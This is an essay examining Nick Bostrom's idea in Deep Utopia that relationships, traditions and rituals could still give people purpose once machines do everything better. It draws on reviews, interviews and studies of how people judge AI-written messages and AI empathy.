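# Sociocultural entanglement as a source of purpose in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

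## The problem of purpose when machines do everything better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded and directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined what might happen if the development of artificial intelligence went wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that it goes well and that machines can do everything better than people can, and he asks what people would then have left to do. One of his answers, which he calls sociocultural entanglement, is that people's ties to one another, to traditions and to shared practices would still require their own effort, because some things count only if a particular person does them. Bostrom lists this answer last, after pleasure, rich experience, activity for its own sake and invented goals, and it is hard to see why he needs it without first understanding the limits of those four.

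The book has an odd form for a work of philosophy. Bostrom writes it mainly as lectures that an older version of himself gives from Monday to Saturday, with a chapter for each day. Students interrupt with questions, a dean cuts a lecture short, and three friends who have gatecrashed the series argue about it afterwards at the public baths. Handouts and parables appear between these scenes. One parable is about a space heater that inherits a fortune from its owner and becomes conscious and superhumanly intelligent.

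The book does not build towards a single claim. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said he meant it as an experience that would prepare readers to think the questions through for themselves, rather than as a thesis followed by an argument, and he denied trying to sell anyone on utopia. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, likewise found the book open-ended, with hedging on several key questions and no conventional conclusion. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, however, a reviewer complains that the book stops with "an abrupt oops, out of time". So the case for sociocultural entanglement is better read as a proposal about where some purpose might survive than as a step in a proof that the future would be good.

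### A world with nothing left to fix

Bostrom starts from technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that afford "a level of control over nature that is close to the maximum" a civilisation could ever achieve. If that power is combined with good governance, the result is what he calls a solved world, in which technology and institutions have dealt with the practical problems that now demand human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this world, where there is no illness, with older utopias, where people still fall ill and goods still run short but society handles these problems more fairly.

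People in such a world would live in a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose would need their effort. Bostrom expects that if anyone reaches this condition, it will be through AI. A civilisation could in principle write ordinary software for every task, but building one system that learns them all looks far easier. He sets aside the dangers on the way, such as AI systems that do not do what people want, or people who use obedient ones to oppress others, though he thinks most of humanity's attention should stay on those dangers for now.

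Some readers doubt that a solved world is possible. Calum Chace, in a review on his own website, points out that every challenge people have solved so far has revealed several new ones, and he expects the pattern to continue. He may well be right, but Bostrom's argument depends little on this forecast, because he also uses the solved world as a "philosophical particle accelerator", an extreme setting for finding out what people value once they have no practical reason to do anything. Someone who thinks the setting will never exist can still learn from it why, for example, a handmade present is better than a bought one.

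A solved world would not give everybody everything they want. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs another 20 metres, and no amount of economic growth will satisfy them both. This suggests that people might go on working, as they roughly have so far. Almost a century ago, John Maynard Keynes predicted that people four to eight times richer than his contemporaries would scarcely need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people now work perhaps a quarter less. They have used most of the gain to buy more things, many of them to keep up with the neighbours.

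That race to outdo others kept people in their jobs because the jobs paid. Someone who wanted a better car than their neighbor's could work more hours to help pay for it. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, people will still want longer yachts, and shipbuilding will still be in demand, but shipyards will have no reason to hire people, so those who want more will no longer be able to earn it by working.

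Bostrom allows some exceptions. When the interviewer Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, asked for examples, Bostrom named priests, prostitutes and politicians, since people may want a human in those roles even if a machine could do the same things. According to Chace, Bostrom also considers jobs where customers would insist on a conscious worker, though conscious machines could take those too if they arrived. Such jobs are probably too few to keep many people employed. They are exceptions because it matters who does them, and sociocultural entanglement rests on the same consideration.

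### From losing jobs to losing reasons

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work to machines "shallow redundancy" and considers it the easier problem. His remedy is a leisure culture that would raise people to live well without employment, through hobbies, sport, the arts, nature, food and conversation. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive and mentions historical precedents that Bostrom gives for it.

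Miloš Agatonović (2025) objects that the thought experiment overlooks how intrinsic work is to meaning and value in human life. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as work. If it means employment, the precedents for a leisure culture are evidence against his objection. If it means effort that something really depends on, he and Bostrom have much the same worry, because Bostrom thinks leisure would lose its point too.

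Bostrom calls this second loss deep redundancy, and exercise is one example. Today, a person without a job still has an excellent reason to go to the gym, because there is no other way to get fit. But at technological maturity, microscopic robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, so anyone who still went to the gym would need a reason other than fitness.

Learning is harder to replace with technology. Bostrom described to Bi what it would take to put a skill straight into someone's brain. A machine would first have to read the configuration of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. It would then have to interpret what they encode, work out which changes would add the skill without damaging old knowledge or altering the personality too much, and physically make those changes. He thinks this is a task for a mature superintelligence, and that until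 one exists the best way to learn is still to read, think, talk and meditate. If the technology did arrive, an edit could supply everything a student gains from spending years on a language.

Much leisure is instrumental. People shop to have things and study to know things. If they could get such results without the effort, a large part of ordinary life would lose its purpose, including, on Bostrom's account, much of parenting.

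People at technological maturity could also have autopotency, the power to change their own minds and mental states at will, so even those who run because they like running could get the same feeling without it. James, who posted notes on the book on Goodreads, reduces the difficulty to two questions about any activity. What change in the world is it supposed to bring about, and couldn't technology do that more efficiently? What state of mind is it supposed to produce, and couldn't one produce that state directly? A person still has a reason to act after both questions only if their doing the thing is part of what somebody wants.

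Autopotency would abolish boredom, too, but Bostrom doubts that this settles the matter. Chace retells Bostrom's example from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs and still exults after carving hundreds of thousands of them. His life is profoundly boring even though he never feels bored. Anyone who thinks Peer is missing something has to accept that more matters in a life than how it feels, and in much of his defence of utopia Bostrom tries to identify what else could matter.

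### The five-ringed defence

Bostrom calls the missing element purpose, by which he means a worthwhile goal that a person can reach only through effort over time and that draws on their abilities. If there is always a shortcut, it is not clear that any goal fits this definition. The Independent reports that he responds with "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, experience texture, activity valued for itself, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he built a similar list starting from nothing, adding one kind of value at a time and considering what was still missing at each stage.

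Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but says might be the most important single thing on the list. *New Book Summary*, a digest from the website To Summarise, adds that pleasure is worth taking seriously because, at technological maturity, it would not have to come with the unpleasant after-effects of today's drugs. Bostrom suspects that many who sneer at a life of bliss would change their minds if they tried it. Still, pleasure by itself brings to mind an addict on a filthy mattress with nothing going on except the feeling, and most people recoil from that.

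The addict has nothing to take pleasure in. Experience texture, the second value, is the mental content that accompanies pleasure, such as seeing that something is beautiful, understanding a truth, or admiring goodness. Bostrom notes that some traditional pictures of heaven offer little more than this, since the blessed contemplate God's perfection and respond with love and happiness. Minds with enhanced capacities could presumably contemplate much more than current ones. Such a life is far more attractive than the addict's life on the mattress, but the people living it are spectators who don't do anything.

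This leads to autotelic activity, which people value for its own sake whether or not it is useful. In a blog post for The Times of Israel, Daniel S. Smith picks out some of Bostrom's modest suggestions, such as building sandcastles, watching birds and engaging in witty banter. Such activity is harder for machines to replace than exercise, because if a machine builds the sandcastle, a person who wanted to spend the afternoon building it loses the activity itself. James writes that he is more or less willing to spend utopia doing things with his friends for the sake of doing them, though pushing Sisyphus's boulder up the hill with them forever appeals to him a lot less. That activity has no aim, so no one could succeed or fail at it.

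Artificial purpose supplies an aim. In the interview, Bostrom treated this and the previous step as one, because many activities cannot exist until someone has set a goal. His example is golf, in which a player tries to get a ball into 18 holes in sequence using only a golf club, which Bostrom describes as an inconvenient implement. The ball did not need to be in any of the holes before the golfer arbitrarily adopted this goal. Having the goal gives the golfer something to practise for, do well or badly at, and care about for an afternoon.

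The restriction to the club has to be part of the golfer's goal. If the goal were simply for the ball to have been in all 18 holes, the sensible course would be to carry it round and drop it in by hand or, in a solved world, to tell a machine to do so. A separate rule against using hands or machines would only obstruct that goal, so the golfer would have a reason to abandon the rule. But if the goal is to get the ball round *by one's own strokes with a club*, a machine cannot achieve it by delivering the ball to the last hole. The same goes for mountaineering, which The Independent gives as another example of artificial purpose. Nobody needs to be on top of Everest, and a climber who wants to have climbed it gains nothing from a lift to the summit.

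People could use this method to create as many goals requiring their own effort as they liked, however capable the machines became. The machines could even help by designing challenges that fully stretched people's enhanced abilities. Bostrom thinks that a future of greatly enjoying the contemplation of beauty and the playing of games already starts to look rich, and it is easy to agree that it is far better than the mattress.

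Golf meets most of the criteria in Bostrom's own definition of purpose, since it takes effort, time and ability. But Bostrom himself questions whether the goal is worthwhile, because nobody really needs the ball to go into the holes, or needs to defeat the monster at the end of a computer game. He told Clearer Thinking that these are "fake purposes in some sense", whereas at present the world is full of things that actually need doing.

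The complaint that a game's goal is made up has more force in a solved world than on a golf course today. A golfer now also has children, a job and a leaking roof to attend to, so this hardly matters. In a solved world there would be no leaking roof to fix, and if artificial purpose were the last resort, every goal would be made up in the same way. People would also know that they had invented their goals and could drop them whenever they liked. With autopotency, they could also remove any regret about doing so. People who find this unsatisfying want what Bostrom calls natural purposes, which do not exist merely because the person who has them made them up. With the fifth ring, sociocultural entanglement, he tries to show that some of these would remain, because a friend's wishes or an inherited tradition can give people goals that they did not invent and that require their own effort.

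## A friend's wish and a parent's care

Bostrom's simplest case for natural purposes needs only two people. He put it to Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, roughly as follows:

1. A cares about B and wants B's preferences to be satisfied.
2. B wants A to do a certain thing, and to do it unaided.
3. If a machine does the thing for A, B does not get what he wanted, because he wanted A to do it.
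4. So A can get what she wants only by doing the thing herself, and she has a purpose that she cannot hand over.

None of this depends on the task being difficult for machines. At technological maturity, a machine could make anything A could make, and make it better, but no invention could make it true that A had made it. Rejecting the conclusion requires doubting that people will care about each other in this way, or that they will have wishes like B's.

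In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson illustrates sociocultural entanglement with a present that someone makes by hand to express a feeling for a person they care about. Suppose A spends three weeks of evenings knitting B a scarf, and one end comes out wider than the other. A machine could have made a warmer, softer, more even scarf in a nicer colour in a minute. If B wants a warm neck, the machine's scarf is better and A has wasted her evenings, but no machine-made scarf can satisfy a wish for one that A knitted. B can have both wishes, and wear the machine's scarf in January while still being glad of A's.

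As in golf, the goal includes a limit on the means, but here B sets the limit. If A gets bored halfway through the scarf, she can stop knitting, but she can't simply decide that B wants something else. Only B can release her, much as only the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it. The purpose is natural in Bostrom's sense because A did not make it up.

B decides how much help counts as cheating. If A had a master knitter's skill implanted in her brain overnight, she could finish a perfect scarf much sooner, and B might or might not regard it as her own work. Bostrom's definition of purpose includes effort over time, so B's wish gives A a purpose only if it rules out most such shortcuts.

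Greenberg's own example was a wedding speech. A guest who effortlessly gets an AI to write one may deliver a very good speech, but Greenberg still feels that the guest hasn't met the obligation and that whoever asked for the speech might be disappointed. Bostrom agreed and called such cases "fairly ubiquitous". He added that the aesthetic significance of a thing often depends on who did it, why and by what means, as well as on the result. The speech is in one way a better example than the scarf, because the couple want to hear what this particular friend thinks of them. They won't find out, even from a good speech, if the friend did no thinking.

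### Evidence that people have such wishes

Psychologists have used chatbots to test something close to this. For the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Scott Claessens and two colleagues ran six preregistered studies in 2025, asking 3,935 British participants what they thought of people who gave various tasks to tools such as ChatGPT. Participants were fairly forgiving about computer code and daily schedules, but much harsher about love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw people who outsourced these as lazier and less caring, even if those people were honest about using AI and had good reasons. They also thought less of the outsourced work itself.

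In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) gave people the same emails but different accounts of who wrote them. Each of 647 American participants read one email from somebody called Alex: a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had generated all four, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written every word and another that Alex had used a chatbot and changed nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, thoughtfulness and intelligence. Ratings were 1.69 standard deviations lower when participants believed Alex had used a chatbot, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. One participant minded that Alex "didn't even take the time to thank me himself".

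Those scores concern the sender, while *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the message's value to the recipient. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies. The researchers said a human had written some of them. Participants found the replies they believed were human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that the human had used AI.

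So people currently care who wrote the message, but it is less clear why. They may want the other person's effort for its own sake, or treat it as evidence that the other person cares. The University of Kent researchers found that participants read low effort as a sign of caring less, and Zhu and Molnar start from signalling theory, which holds that a message is more credible if the sender gives something up to send it.

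If effort matters only as evidence of affection, technology could make it unnecessary, just as it could make going to the gym unnecessary. A scan of A's brain might show B how fond she is of him far more reliably than a scarf could, and he would then have no reason to want her to knit one. Bostrom's argument works only if B would still, to some extent, want her to knit it after the scan. Many people probably would, since someone who has been certain of a friend's affection for thirty years still wants that friend to write the speech. But the experiments don't separate the two explanations, so they are better evidence of what people wish for now than of which wishes would last.

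### The gift of purpose

If friends' wishes create purposes, friends could deliberately give each other purposes. Bostrom told Greenberg that someone could do this by adopting a preference that a friend do a certain thing, or by arranging to be happier if the friend does it. In her Arena Magazine review, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis quotes the book's name for this, the "gift of purpose".

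Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds the idea "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, using technology to cause the sadness if it doesn't come naturally. The friend then has to climb Everest to rescue the pledger from misery. The pledger agrees because giving a friend a purpose is also a way of making a difference.

By the letter of Bostrom's definition, the climber's purpose is natural because someone else created it. This is little comfort to a climber who knows why the pledge exists. Like the goal in golf, the climber's goal met no need, at least until a friend arranged to be miserable unless the climber achieved it. This is similar to breaking a neighbour's window to give him something to mend. The window then needs mending, but a neighbour who found out would probably prefer that it had never been broken.

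Bostrom concedes that the bare case of A and B is "a bit hokey perhaps", but says that "subtler versions of this are actually quite common", and gives shared traditions as his example. Alexander also suggests a more natural version, in which someone competes in a sporting event that their community cares about, such as the World Cup.

One way to distinguish these versions from the gimmick is to ask whether B would still have the wish if A already had plenty to do. Bostrom did not offer Greenberg this test. Couples today want speeches even from very busy friends, and nobody thinks they ask in order to give the friend something to do. The pledger, by contrast, would have had no interest in Everest if the friend had been busy. Many cases fall in between. A father who lets his small daughter stir the pancake batter would be quicker alone, and he is partly finding her something to do, but he also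 likes making pancakes with her. It would be odd to call her stirring fake just because he is partly keeping her occupied.

Alexander then considers people who want to make a positive difference that doesn't depend on someone else's decision to give them a purpose. He thinks the best the book can offer them is religious ritual or something like it. This seems too harsh, because the wedding speech also meets his condition. The couple's reason for asking their friend to speak was not to give the friend a purpose.

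### Edited wishes and perfect counterfeits

Autopotency raises a different problem, because if B can change his own desires, he can save A three weeks of knitting by deleting his wish for the scarf. Bostrom did not discuss this with Greenberg, but someone defending the argument could reply that deleting a wish doesn't satisfy it. If a girl longs to be a pianist, her parents don't fulfil her ambition by giving her a pill that removes it. This reply works if A wants B to get what he cares about, but not if she only wants him to have no frustrated wishes, since deleting the wish would achieve that as well as the scarf would.

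The same defender could add that B has little reason to take the pill. Wanting some things from A in particular is part of being her friend, and if he wanted nothing from her that a machine couldn't supply, some of the friendship would be lost. That seems right, but A's purpose still lasts only as long as B's wish. Someone who misses the kind of purpose the world forces on people, such as having to earn the rent, will not find it here. Autopotency also makes B look a little more like the Everest pledger, since either could switch off the wish.

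Davis, in Arena Magazine, doubts that present-day desires would last. She expects that any humans who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to change. If she is right, the argument still holds for people with wishes like B's, but there may not be many of them.

A could also cheat by having a machine knit a scarf with convincing mistakes and telling B that she had made it herself. This kind of cheating already works with written messages. Zhu and Molnar gave another group of participants the email with no information about its origin, and Alex scored 0.43, about the same as when participants believed that Alex had written every word. Yet 46% of all the participants had used a chatbot within the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone. Even when the researchers told a further group that the email might have come from either Alex or a chatbot, the score fell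 only to 0.13. The researchers calculated that this group put the chance that it came from a chatbot at about one in five.

The fake scarf would probably fool B and make him happy, but he wanted A to knit him a scarf, and she hasn't. A knows this, and if she aimed to satisfy his wish, she has failed. She has succeeded only if all she cared about was how he felt. Anyone who thought Peer was missing something when he delighted in his chair legs can say the same about B and his scarf. This is again a reply on Bostrom's behalf, although he says something very similar about parents.

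### Parents and their substitutes

In the book, Bostrom is less sure than most parents would be that children will go on needing their parents whatever happens to jobs. He writes, in a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, and that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Parents could not argue that a child needs somebody imperfect, because the AI nanny in this scenario would be, as Davis describes it, "flawed in all the right ways".

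In 2025, Bi asked Bostrom to consider an AI that was better than a parent at changing nappies, teaching and emotional support, and bet that most people still wouldn't want to outsource their whole role as a parent. Bostrom answered that relationships are among the more plausible remaining sources of purpose. A robot surrogate might be better in some respects, he said, but replacing the parent with it would lose the value of continuing the existing relationship. He thought this could be true even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the swap. Someone else would be playing the role, and that alone might be bad for anyone who cares about "truth in relationships".

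Both claims can be true, because they concern different effects of the same act. Suppose a father reads to his son at bedtime. The robot would have picked a better book, done the voices properly and noticed that the boy was worried about school, so the son is slightly worse off. But by reading the story himself, the father carries on a relationship that the robot could not have carried on for him. Whether he should read it depends on how much each effect matters. Bostrom's word "slightly" is important because it is reasonable to accept clumsy voices for the sake of having one's father do them, but not a missed case of meningitis. In a solved world, the father would presumably leave diagnosis to the robot.

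The two-person argument fits parenting less well than it fits the scarf. B preferred the uneven scarf, and he is the one who would be cold if it let in a draught. A baby has made no such choice, and has no wish for its own parent, rather than a perfect substitute, to change its nappy. If parents accept small harms partly so that they can keep a purpose, those harms fall on the baby. Bostrom's answer to Bi also concerns an existing relationship, so it leaves open whether parents should begin one with a newborn whom robots could look after from birth. Many adults would be upset to learn that a robot had secretly brought them up in their father's place, which is some reason to think that children have an interest in being raised by a real parent. But people who had grown up among robot parents might not be upset.

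The difficulty shrinks as the child gets older. A six-year-old who wants her mother, not a replica, at the school play has the kind of wish the argument requires. Parents have such wishes about their children too. Cuthbertson mentions a child's drawing for its parents as one of the few things an AI could not do better.

Even if parenting still has a point in a solved world, it may take up too little of a person's life to provide their purpose. Chace reports that people would live too long for it to do so. Twenty years spent bringing up a child is a quarter of an 80-year life but only 2% of a 1,000-year one. The relationship could continue for the rest of the parent's life, though a grown-up child would ask much less of the parent.

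### AI companions

All these cases depend on people wanting things from one another, and people might want less from one another if they came to prefer the company of machines. Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who doesn't feel that way about all her friends. Bostrom replied that if AI systems became better company, people would lose one way of being practically useful to each other.

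Most people's first thought is that spending time with real people is much better than spending it with AI companions. Bostrom understands this initial "yuck" and is not recommending such companions, but he wants to work out whether the reaction makes sense or is just a prejudice or a habit of his generation. He imagines that people who grow up with AI companions might regard the views of "us old fogies" as a hang-up, and says it is hard to form an opinion on the matter that reflects more than one's own upbringing and personality.

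In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report four studies in which participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to an event, which was imaginary in the first three studies and came from their own lives in the last. On average, participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI's responses higher. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. The humans were all strangers, such as research assistants and crisis responders, so the results don't show how ChatGPT would have compared with a friend.

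The participants' ages bear on Bostrom's suspicion. In two of the studies, students aged 19 on average chose the human 58% and 62% of the time. In the other two, where the average age was about 38, the figures were 57% and 58%. The younger participants showed no sign of caring less about human company. This is weak evidence, since the studies differed in other ways and even the students had spent most of their childhoods without capable chatbots.

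Greenberg had a different reason for preferring people. It matters to him that whoever he talks to is conscious, and he thought talking to an AI that wasn't would lose much of its meaning. Bostrom suspected that people would stop thinking about this once they were in the habit of talking to AIs, and pointed out that some AI companions might in fact be conscious. This possibility also affects the two-person argument, because a conscious companion that really wanted A to do something herself could take B's place, and her purpose would be as natural as one from a human friend. If the companion only behaved as though it wanted something, there might be no wish for A to satisfy, even if she never found out.

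## Traditions, ancestors and rituals

People feel many obligations that no particular living person placed on them, such as fasting on a certain day or eating the family's usual dish at New Year. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people share commitments to traditions that they "might just want to uphold", and that to uphold them they may have to take part themselves. If they built robots to perform the rituals instead, the tradition would not count as continued.

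Bostrom limited this claim to "certain types of tradition", and the argument depends on that limit because machines could replace people in other traditions. If a village has cleared its irrigation ditch every April for four hundred years just to get water to the fields, a machine could do the job instead. But a robot can't fast on someone's behalf on Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement. Scott Alexander gives this example in Astral Codex Ten, along with going to church at Easter. For atheists, he suggests the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine could store her letters and recite them daily, but her descendants would still have to remember her themselves.

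Many traditions serve both practical and social purposes. The villagers may notice that ditch day was also the only day of the year when they all had lunch together. Once the machine does the digging, they can drop the custom, keep only the lunch, or go on digging because their grandparents dug. Similarly, churches still light candles, although electric bulbs have given better light for more than a century.

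Taking part in a tradition doesn't always demand enough of a person to amount to a purpose in Bostrom's sense. An Easter service takes about an hour, while a boy may practise for months to chant from the Torah at his bar mitzvah. At technological maturity, a brain edit could teach him the chant overnight, and his community would have to decide whether that counted, much as B had to decide about the scarf. The same question would arise if someone switched off her hunger on the morning of a fast.

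This case looks less contrived than the one with two friends, because nobody alive invented the demand. Jews kept Yom Kippur in centuries when they had more than enough to do, and nobody founded the fast to keep their descendants occupied. The demand is also harder to remove, because a dead grandmother can't withdraw her wish the way B could delete his wish for a scarf. The living members of a tradition can still revise it, and they often do.

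If people in a solved world founded a festival purely to have something to organise, it would give them an artificial purpose, as golf does. But descendants who inherited the festival five hundred years later would have a natural purpose, by the letter of Bostrom's definition. This may be less of a trick than it looks, since some customs that people now love probably began for poor reasons too, and it isn't obvious that anyone who found this out should love them less.

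### Why the past gives anyone a reason

The age of a demand doesn't show that anyone should meet it. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, begins his discussion of this problem with a dilemma in "The Normativity of Tradition", long excerpts of which appear in the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler*. If people follow a tradition because others acted that way before them, that alone can't be a reason, or everything anyone has ever done would be a reason to do it again. If they follow it for values it embodies, such as charity, then those values supply the reason and the tradition is superfluous.

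Scheffler responds by listing twelve considerations in favour of keeping a tradition, many of which depend on the tradition actually existing. Several would soon lose their force in a solved world. Traditions coordinate people, save them from deliberating, store experience and show them how to apply vague ideals, but a superintelligent adviser could presumably do all of that better.

Loyalty has better prospects, because nobody can be loyal on someone else's behalf. If a woman's parents and grandparents lit candles every Friday and cared about doing it, she can express her loyalty to them by lighting candles herself. Scheffler also writes about integrity. He suggests that people formed by a tradition may come to stand for its values, so that they are true to themselves when they keep it. He describes the members of a tradition as a "custodial chain", in which each person inherits something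 of value and looks after it for those who come next.

Other items on Bostrom's list concern comfort. He suggests that someone who orders the same coffee in the same café every morning gains something like a home in time, and that a tradition offers a larger one that extends beyond a single life. If only the feeling matters, autopotency, the ability to change one's own mental states at will, could provide it without the ritual. But no change to a person's brain could make it true that she had kept up what her great-grandparents handed down.

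The chain of inheritance would look odd if people stopped dying, because an heir normally takes over from someone who has died. If a great-great-grandmother still hosts the family dinner, nobody needs to take over from her. People who died before the solved world arrived would still have claims on the living, but their lives would recede further and further into the past.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, objects that these considerations explain why people treat tradition as an authority but don't show that it is rational to value tradition for its own sake, a question Scheffler deliberately sets aside. He argues that the pull of loyalty may come from closeness to a particular person and have nothing to do with the tradition. Even a "rabid traditionalist" identifies with only some of a tradition's values, and people's ideas of who they are change. A family could provide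 a custodial chain just as well as a tradition could. Kumar also asks whether someone who can't celebrate Christmas misses the festival or the friends and family she would have spent it with.

Bostrom can accept most of this. If she misses her family, she still has a reason to be at the table herself, and a robot can't take her place. Kumar bases the reason on the people rather than the tradition, but that doesn't make it any easier to delegate. A more serious limit is that, as Scheffler himself concludes, a tradition gives its participants reasons that outsiders may not share. This part of Bostrom's argument therefore offers no source of purpose to someone who grew up without traditions or gladly left them.

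The grandmother example raises a further difficulty, since it is unclear how anyone can do something for a person who no longer exists. The fake scarf example helps, because B would never find out that he hadn't got what he wanted. If a wish can go unmet without the wisher noticing, it is much easier to accept that a dead woman's wish can go unmet too. The difference between the cases may still seem large, because B at least exists. But in practice people fairly readily accept that they can do something for the dead, for example when they choose the hymns their father wanted at his funeral.

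In *Care of the Dead*, Ford, Foster and Martel (2025) defend the much stronger view that the dead are in some real sense still alive. Ford, a Buddhist, keeps photographs of dead relatives on a home altar. When his family spends an evening playing games or watching films, he lights incense there because he wants to include the dead in the fun. Another example in the essay is an imagined cellist who has practised Luigi Boccherini's sonatas for so many years that she feels she knows the composer, who died more than two centuries ago. Ford, Foster and Martel claim that the thoughts of the dead live on as patterns in brains and artefacts, and that these patterns, like organisms, use matter, energy and information to persist and reproduce.

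Taken literally, the theory rather weakens Bostrom's case. If a page of musical notation can help to keep a piece of Boccherini alive, a robot that stored the sonatas and played them every night could presumably do so too. The examples help him more than the theory does. A robot might make fewer mistakes than the cellist, but if it played in her place, she would no longer be getting to know Boccherini through her own hands. And sending a robot to light the incense for Ford would be a strange way for a family to invite its relatives to join in.

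### Quiet values

People already have these reasons, yet few build their lives around them. Speaking to Clearer Thinking, Bostrom attributes this to injustice, pain and the need to earn a living, which now obscure what he calls quiet or subtle values, as the sun hides the stars at noon. These values include honouring ancestors, upholding traditions and giving a beautiful shape to one's life and relationships. If people one day dealt with all the urgent needs, the quiet values would come into view, and it would be appropriate for people to become more sensitive to them, as pupils widen in the dark.

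Bostrom claims that certain reasons already exist, rather than supposing that technology would create new values. He thinks stronger reasons now crowd them out, and that once those are gone, the weaker ones should count for more in deciding how to live.

However, "count for more" could mean either that a reason outranks the others that remain or that its own weight increases. Suppose that the reason to tend a grandmother's grave has a weight of 1 and the reason to look after a sick child has a weight of 100. When no child is ever sick, the first reason may be the strongest one left, but its weight is still 1. Its rank is enough to tell someone what to do with a free afternoon. It won't reassure anyone who fears that life in a solved world would be empty, because they fear that the remaining reasons add up to very little.

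Bostrom seems to want the stronger reading. He says that the importance of these things would be "up-calibrated", and that it would make sense to care more about them because today's important things would be gone. This requires the further premise that how much a person should care about something depends partly on what else there is to care about. The premise has some plausibility. A bride who weeps over the wrong napkins has lost her sense of proportion, because there are so many worse things to weep over. If there were nothing worse, it would be harder to say what her mistake was, though the napkins would still be trivial. The star image by itself supports the weaker reading, on which the quiet values merely lack competition, unless people underrate those values now. That is possible too, since stars look faint only because they are far away.

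Some quiet values may also depend on loud ones. A harvest festival celebrates food that might not have come, and a day of rest is a relief from work. If nobody had gone hungry or worked in ten thousand years, both would lose much of their meaning. They might survive as commemorations, like Passover, when Jews still celebrate an escape from slavery that none of them lived through.

Bostrom counts aesthetic reasons among the quiet values. As with the wedding speech, they depend on who does something, why, and how. He suggests that in a solved world people's lives might become more like artworks, and that people would often have to do things themselves to give those artworks the meaning they wanted. The Independent quotes his idea that each day could be "arranged with artistic ingenuity".

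A pilgrimage fits all three conditions. A widow might walk five hundred miles to Santiago de Compostela because she promised her husband she would. She ends up in the same square as a tourist who flew there, but what she has done depends on her making the journey herself, because of the promise, and on foot. If she takes a lift for the last four hundred miles, or sends a robot instead, she hasn't kept her promise.

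An AI could probably design a more beautiful life than most people could. But if it planned every day, the result would be largely the AI's work, even though a person lived it. Anyone who wanted to design their own life would have to accept a clumsier result. It is also unclear whether the complaint about golf applies to such projects, since people who decide to give their lives a certain shape have chosen their own goal. They can't choose whether the result is beautiful, though, so the goal is less arbitrary than getting a ball into a hole.

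### Religion with the answers known

The description of EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, a podcast interview with Bostrom, raises the possibility that religion would "even become more necessary" in a world without struggle. Alexander doubts that religion would survive, because people with vastly enhanced intelligence might work out which religion, if any, is true. If the answer is atheism, he thinks, relying on religion for purpose fails. If one religion is true, people would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would be "no more meaningful than doing our taxes".

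The comparison with taxes is weaker than it looks, because a person who owes taxes has a real reason to pay them, even if paying is dull. If God existed and wanted people to worship in person, they would have about as natural a purpose as possible. Worship would lose its mystery, but how much that matters depends on why people worship. Church might well feel like filling in a form to someone who goes to avoid punishment, but it might not to someone who goes out of love, since people don't enjoy visiting their friends any less for being certain that the friends exist.

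Atheism would do more damage. Kumar points out that if a culture entirely rejects the values behind a tradition, the tradition's guidance on applying them also loses its significance. People cannot sincerely worship a God they know does not exist, but they can still keep a fast because their grandparents kept it. Alexander's own example of the grandmother does not depend on God either. Ford's practice with the incense also doesn't require an answer first, since he and his co-authors think people begin such practices before they find the sense in them.

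People might also choose not to learn the answer. Bostrom told Bi that anyone with an extremely long life might prefer to spread out the great mysteries, and that ignorance could become scarce, something to save like a rare bottle of champagne. He was talking about the eternal questions of philosophy, but the idea applies here too. Alexander notes that the book briefly mentions zones without utopia's technology, and wonders whether people who regretted learning the truth could go there to have the knowledge erased and their IQ lowered to 100. Leaving the question unanswered is the more attractive option because it deceives nobody, whereas people who discover that their religion is false and then erase the discovery are deceiving themselves.

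Alexander also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or confess and atone if they could edit the sinfulness out of themselves. Prayer seems the easier case, because believers also pray to give thanks and praise, and people in a solved world would have much to be thankful for. An edit could stop a man from being cruel again, but if he had been cruel to his brother for twenty years, he would still owe his brother an apology, and only he could make it.

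This reply works only while there are old wrongs to atone for. People who had edited out their faults before doing any harm would have nothing to confess. They would also find it easy to be good. Alexander lists living a decent life free of sin among the things robots can't do for anyone, but for these people it would no longer take the effort that Bostrom's definition of purpose requires. A religious community could forbid the edits, as some communities now refuse certain technologies. Its members would then have to struggle to be good again, but they would also treat one another with some avoidable cruelty, and it is hard to see why a loving God would want that.

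### Whose traditions would last

Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, complains that Bostrom addresses his question to people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". He says people from other cultures and from the past would find less in the book about how to fulfil their desires. For example, Bostrom says little about honour or the pleasure of hearing the laments of people one has conquered.

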